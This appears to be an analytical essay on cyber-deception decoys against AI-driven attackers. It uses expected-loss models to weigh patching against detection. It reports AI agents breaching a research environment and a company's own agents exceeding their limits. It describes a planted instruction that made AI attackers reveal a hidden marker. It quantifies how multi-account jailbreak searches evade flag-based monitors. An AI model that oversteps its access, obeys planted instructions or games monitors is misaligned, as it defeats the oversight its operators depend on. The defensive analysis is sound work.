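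OpenAI's main programme is repair. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory", an automated operation that continuously finds, confirms and fixes flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the company's models also search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, a form of hardening.

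In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, Anthropic expects AI models to find vast numbers of old flaws within 24 months and combine them into working attacks. A summary on daily.dev lists the company's main recommendations, which are to patch faster, scan your own code before attackers do, tie login credentials to physical devices, shut down unneeded systems, and use AI to sort through incidents. The list doesn't include decoys. CISA and OpenAI recommend adding decoys to other defences, and neither suggests them as a substitute for repair.

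### Why earlier products stalled

Decoys have attracted official and commercial interest before. Zeltser wrote in November 2026 that earlier waves of enthusiasm ended in disappointment mainly because decoys had to compete for defenders' attention. No major security framework, contract or insurance policy required decoys, so teams that were behind on basic work put them off. Buyers also saw a deception product as one more system to maintain. Larger security companies bought most of the leading suppliers in 2021 and 2022 and now include decoys in some of their products.

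Zeltser judges whether this wave of interest in decoys is different by how much attention defenders can spare. Of the six barriers Zeltser lists, AI has clearly removed only one, the belief that decoys were unnecessary. Decoys can now expose an intruder who used a flaw that nobody has patched, or a company's own AI agent that exceeds its limits. Three other barriers have partly eased, because decoys take less work to install, government guidance recommends them, and new investment has gone to independent suppliers. But defenders still have little time, and decoys produce few visible results.

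AI has probably made the shortage of time worse, because the many newly found flaws that make decoys more attractive also give security teams more patches to install. A 2026 emergency briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS and others listed deception ninth of 11 actions, to begin within 90 days. Most of the actions it rated critical were to begin that week. Zeltser therefore doubts that deception will become a standard control in this wave, and advises teams to plant decoys as part of other work. For example, a team cleaning up old passwords can leave a few fake ones behind.

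### Upkeep and false confidence

A canary's owner may hear nothing from it for years, either because nobody has touched it or because its alerts go to an employee who has left. The owner can find out which only by triggering it on purpose, and someone has to remember to run that test.

Many owners don't even update their honeypots. In the internet-wide survey of public honeypots, 27 percent of those that imitate SSH, the standard remote-login service, had not been updated for at least 31 months. The survey doesn't cover decoys inside company networks, which outsiders can't check. A neglected honeypot is riskier than a neglected fake key, because attackers can exploit its software. The US government's standard security controls therefore call for isolating decoys, and mention that some uses may need legal advice, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC-26*.

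Keeping a decoy believable takes work of its own. TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* points out that a decoy that doesn't fit its surroundings looks artificial, while one that copies them too closely can reveal how the real network is arranged or how the company names its machines. The security consultant Katie Barnett told ITPro that even ready-made products need careful placement, tuning and maintenance. She thinks the biggest mistake is to install decoys without deciding what would count as success.

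A decoy also has to suit the attacker. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig told Infosecurity Magazine that her team planted a file in a vulnerable system, instructing any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker the team tracked obeyed, while a human attacker opened the file twice and ignored the instruction. This result looks better than those of recent tests in which planted instructions failed, but it means little if Sysdig used the marker to decide which attackers were AI-driven. A defender who expects both human and AI attackers needs decoys that work on both, such as fake passwords.

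### A model of the choice

Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker gets in during a year, and $q$ the chance that the defender catches the intruder in time to prevent serious harm. Expected loss is then proportional to

$$p(1-q).$$

Lowering $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ reduces this by $\delta(1-q)$, and raising $q$ by the same amount reduces it by $\delta p$. A small improvement in prevention therefore helps more than an equal improvement in detection when $1-q > p$, and less when $1-q < p$.

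Suppose that an intrusion costs a million dollars if nobody catches it in time, and that the chance of entry is 50 percent:

| | $q = 0.2$ | $q = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, in dollars | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Saved by lowering $p$ by one percentage point | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Saved by raising $q$ by one percentage point | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A defender who rarely catches intruders should work on keeping them out. Keeping intruders out helps less when the defender would have caught most of them anyway, so a defender who usually catches them should work on catching even more.

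The rule assumes that every percentage point is equally hard to gain, which is doubtful. The loss is proportional to the chance of entry multiplied by the chance of missing an intruder, so halving either one halves the loss. In the right-hand column, 50 percent of attackers get in and the defender misses 40 percent of those, so taking one point off the miss rate reduces the loss more than taking one point off the entry rate. But if halving one rate takes as much effort as halving the other, the defender has no reason to prefer either.

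So costs have to come in. If one point of prevention costs $c_p$ and one point of detection costs $c_q$, the next dollar should go to prevention when

$$\frac{1-q}{c_p} > \frac{p}{c_q}.$$

With $q = 0.2$, prevention remains the better choice as long as a point of prevention costs less than 1.6 times as much as a point of detection. The first few canaries may well be cheap enough to make detection the better choice. Later ones add less. At the rate people took bait in the questionnaire, going from three canaries to ten raises the chance of an alarm only from 75 to 99 percent.

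An alarm helps only if it gets a response in time, so decoys alone catch an intruder with probability $q = dr$, where $d$ is again the chance that the intruder touches a decoy and $r$ is the chance of a timely response. With $d = 0.75$, three canaries catch 60 percent of intruders when $r$ is 0.8, but less than 4 percent when $r$ is 0.05. A defender with such a low $r$ should spend money on answering alarms before buying more decoys.

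For many defenders, the first steps in prevention are cheap too. The NCSC's November 2026 annual review, summarised in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, found that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak credentials and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Most known flaws already have a fix, and a company can require a second login factor without knowing anything about decoys. When decoys are compared with these repairs, the sixth premise is probably false for anything more elaborate than a few canaries.

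False confidence can also be costly in this model. Suppose a defender believes that $q$ is 0.6, but the alarms are broken and it is really 0.2. The expected loss is 400,000 dollars instead of 200,000, and a defender who follows the rule will invest in detection when prevention would save more. If the defender also puts off patches because the decoys seem to be working, and the chance of entry rises to 60 percent, the expected loss becomes 480,000 dollars, and the defender would have done better with no decoys.

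Decoys that work can also take time away from patching. If they raise $q$ from 0.2 to 0.3, they are still worthwhile unless the neglected patching raises $p$ above 57 percent.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

- Repair can improve detection. Closing a real leak makes attackers more dependent on the bait, and dividing a network into separate parts slows them down.
- Detection can improve prevention. An alarm may reveal a flaw that nobody knew about, and once the defender fixes it, $p$ falls.
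- An AI attacker can come back. If a defender leaves a known flaw open and catches 90 percent of attempts to use it, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. A patch stops all ten.
- Harm is rarely all or nothing, so a late alarm can still reduce it.
- Both measures can disrupt ordinary work, since a bad patch can stop a program from running and the company's own agents can set off decoys.

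Attackers can try repeatedly, which is the strongest reason to patch a known flaw even when detection is good. This reason is weaker for flaws that nobody has found, because the defender can't patch them. For those, the choice is between decoys, hardening and searching for more flaws.

### A small firm without monitoring staff

CISA wrote its guide partly for small and medium-sized organisations. A firm with no list of its own systems, and nobody to read alerts, isn't ready for a honeypot, which would be one more server that nobody looks after. Such a firm has less reason to avoid a fake login, provided that the alert reaches someone who can act on it.

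The Washington think tank FDD (2021) describes a week-long trial at a small nonprofit, involving its outside IT and security companies. FDD notes that an alert about a real user's account could be one of dozens that day, whereas defenders can respond immediately to an alert about a decoy account.

Suppose the firm would lose 100,000 dollars in an intrusion that nobody stops, has a 30 percent chance of a break-in each year, and currently catches no one. Three canaries again have a 75 percent chance of being touched. The other values are also invented:

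| Measure | Chance of entry | Caught in time | Expected loss, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 30,000 |
| Canaries, with alerts to a rarely read mailbox ($r = 0.1$) | 30% | 7.5% | 27,750 |
| Canaries, with an outside supplier responding ($r = 0.5$) | 30% | 37.5% | 18,750 |
| Managed updates and stronger logins | 15% | 0% | 15,000 |
| Managed updates, stronger logins and the supplier | 15% | 37.5% | 9,375 |

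The firm should start by paying a provider to install its updates. This requires no technical skill within the firm, and PHP sites with such a provider received the October fix far sooner than those without. Canaries are worth adding once the firm has arranged for someone to respond to their alerts. The supplier also needs permission to lock an account without asking first, since some AI attackers need less than an hour.

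### A large network with old systems that nobody can patch

Hospitals, factories and water companies may depend on equipment whose maker no longer issues updates, or that they can't switch off long enough to install them. For this equipment $p$ is high, and lowering it may mean replacing machines. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, a point of detection saves slightly more than a point of prevention, 8 units compared with 7, so detection is better even if they cost the same. If a point of prevention costs ten times as much, detection saves more than 11 times as much for the same money.

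The NCSC found that deception can provide visibility in many old or unusual systems. Owners often can't install modern monitoring software on these systems, but they can place a decoy beside an old machine without altering the machine. However, Rouxii's agents identified off-the-shelf imitations of industrial controllers at least 90 percent of the time once they had guidance. A fake login on the computers engineers use to reach the equipment is harder to recognise, and an intruder will probably find it earlier.

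Patching is only one form of repair. The operator can also separate the old machines from the office network, remove their internet connections, and limit who can send them commands. These measures leave fewer routes to the machines, and decoys can then cover the few that remain.

Response is the harder problem in these networks. OpenAI argues in its playbook for defenders that people alone can't keep pace with agents. But software that cuts off a suspicious connection might also stop a pump or a ventilator. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects automated defence to struggle to keep up with AI attackers because attackers don't have to worry about breaking things. The NCSC suggests automating the least risky actions first, and many of these only advise a person. The operator could let software lock an office account immediately but leave shutting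 down a control link to an engineer. The engineer will be in time only if the intruder touches a decoy early, which is another reason to place decoys where intruders will reach them well before the equipment.

### A company that runs a public AI model

A company that offers a model online can't remove every jailbreak, but it has two advantages over the other defenders. When it improves the model or its filters, every user gets the change at once, without waiting weeks for customers to install it. It can also examine every prompt and reply, while most networks record only part of what an intruder does.

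On the other hand, harmful instructions leave the system as soon as the model gives them. There is no later stage in which to catch the attacker, as there is after a break-in to a network, so detection has to work during the search for a jailbreak. Suppose each prompt succeeds with probability $s$ or raises a flag with probability $f$, and the company suspends an account at its third flag. If the prompts are independent, the attacker succeeds before the suspension with probability

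$$1 - \left(\frac{f}{s+f}\right)^3.$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $f = 0.2$, this is 13.6 percent. Better training that halves $s$ lowers it to 7.1 percent. A monitor that doubles $f$ does the same but will probably also flag more innocent users, so hardening is better here unless it makes the model refuse more legitimate requests.

Both are weaker against an attacker with more accounts. With ten accounts, an attacker succeeds at least once 77 percent of the time, or 52 percent after the improvement. The company should therefore first make accounts harder to obtain and look for links between them. It should then use misdirection for requests where a false answer is hard to check and unlikely to hurt an innocent user.

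The same company also has an ordinary network, which its own models may attack during tests. Canary keys would be easy to place in its test environments, where an agent has no reason to use a key that nobody gave it. The company could decide beforehand to stop a run as soon as an agent uses one. Staff on duty would then not have to decide how to respond to the alert, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026 when they let a run continue.
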